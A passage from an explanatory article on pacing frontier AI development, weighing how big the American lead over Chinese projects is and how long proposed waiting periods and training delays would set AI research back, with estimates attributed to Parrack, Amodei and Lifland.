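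Parrack's estimate is speculative. If AI becomes able to do most AI research itself, a rival's two-month lead could matter more than it would now, and the rival might keep it. The estimate also assumes that export controls hold and that nobody steals the leading models. Parrack accepts that a lead is of little use if a foreign state can copy the weights overnight, and wants companies to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. He points out that OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might therefore set companies back less than it appears to.

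All these arguments depend on how far the American companies' internal models are ahead of the best Chinese project. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's seven-month average for released models and adds two months for internal ones. With a nine-month lead, the American companies could pause for six months and still be three months ahead, even if the Chinese project kept its pace. If the lead were only three months, which is the public lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same pause would leave them three months behind. People on either side can pick the figure that suits them. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all. He exaggerates somewhat, since the estimates agree that the lag is measured in months, but they differ enough to change whether the American companies would still lead after a six-month pause.

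### Shorter delays

The proposals under discussion at the end of 2026 are much milder than a six-month pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Among other measures, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This is meant to prevent models from building their successors faster than people can check them.

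In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates what this and two voluntary steps by Anthropic would do. He works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks |
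| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The last figure is low because research continues while the training run waits, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. If the estimates are roughly right, the longest of these measures would use up half of a four-month lead and a quarter of an eight-month one. Sacks's objection is therefore much weaker against these measures than against a long pause.

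Lifland objects that such measures achieve too little. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. On that view, leads of four, eight and 12 months are all far too short, so the differences between them hardly matter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. The lag would then determine how long the negotiators had before the pause erased the United States' lead.
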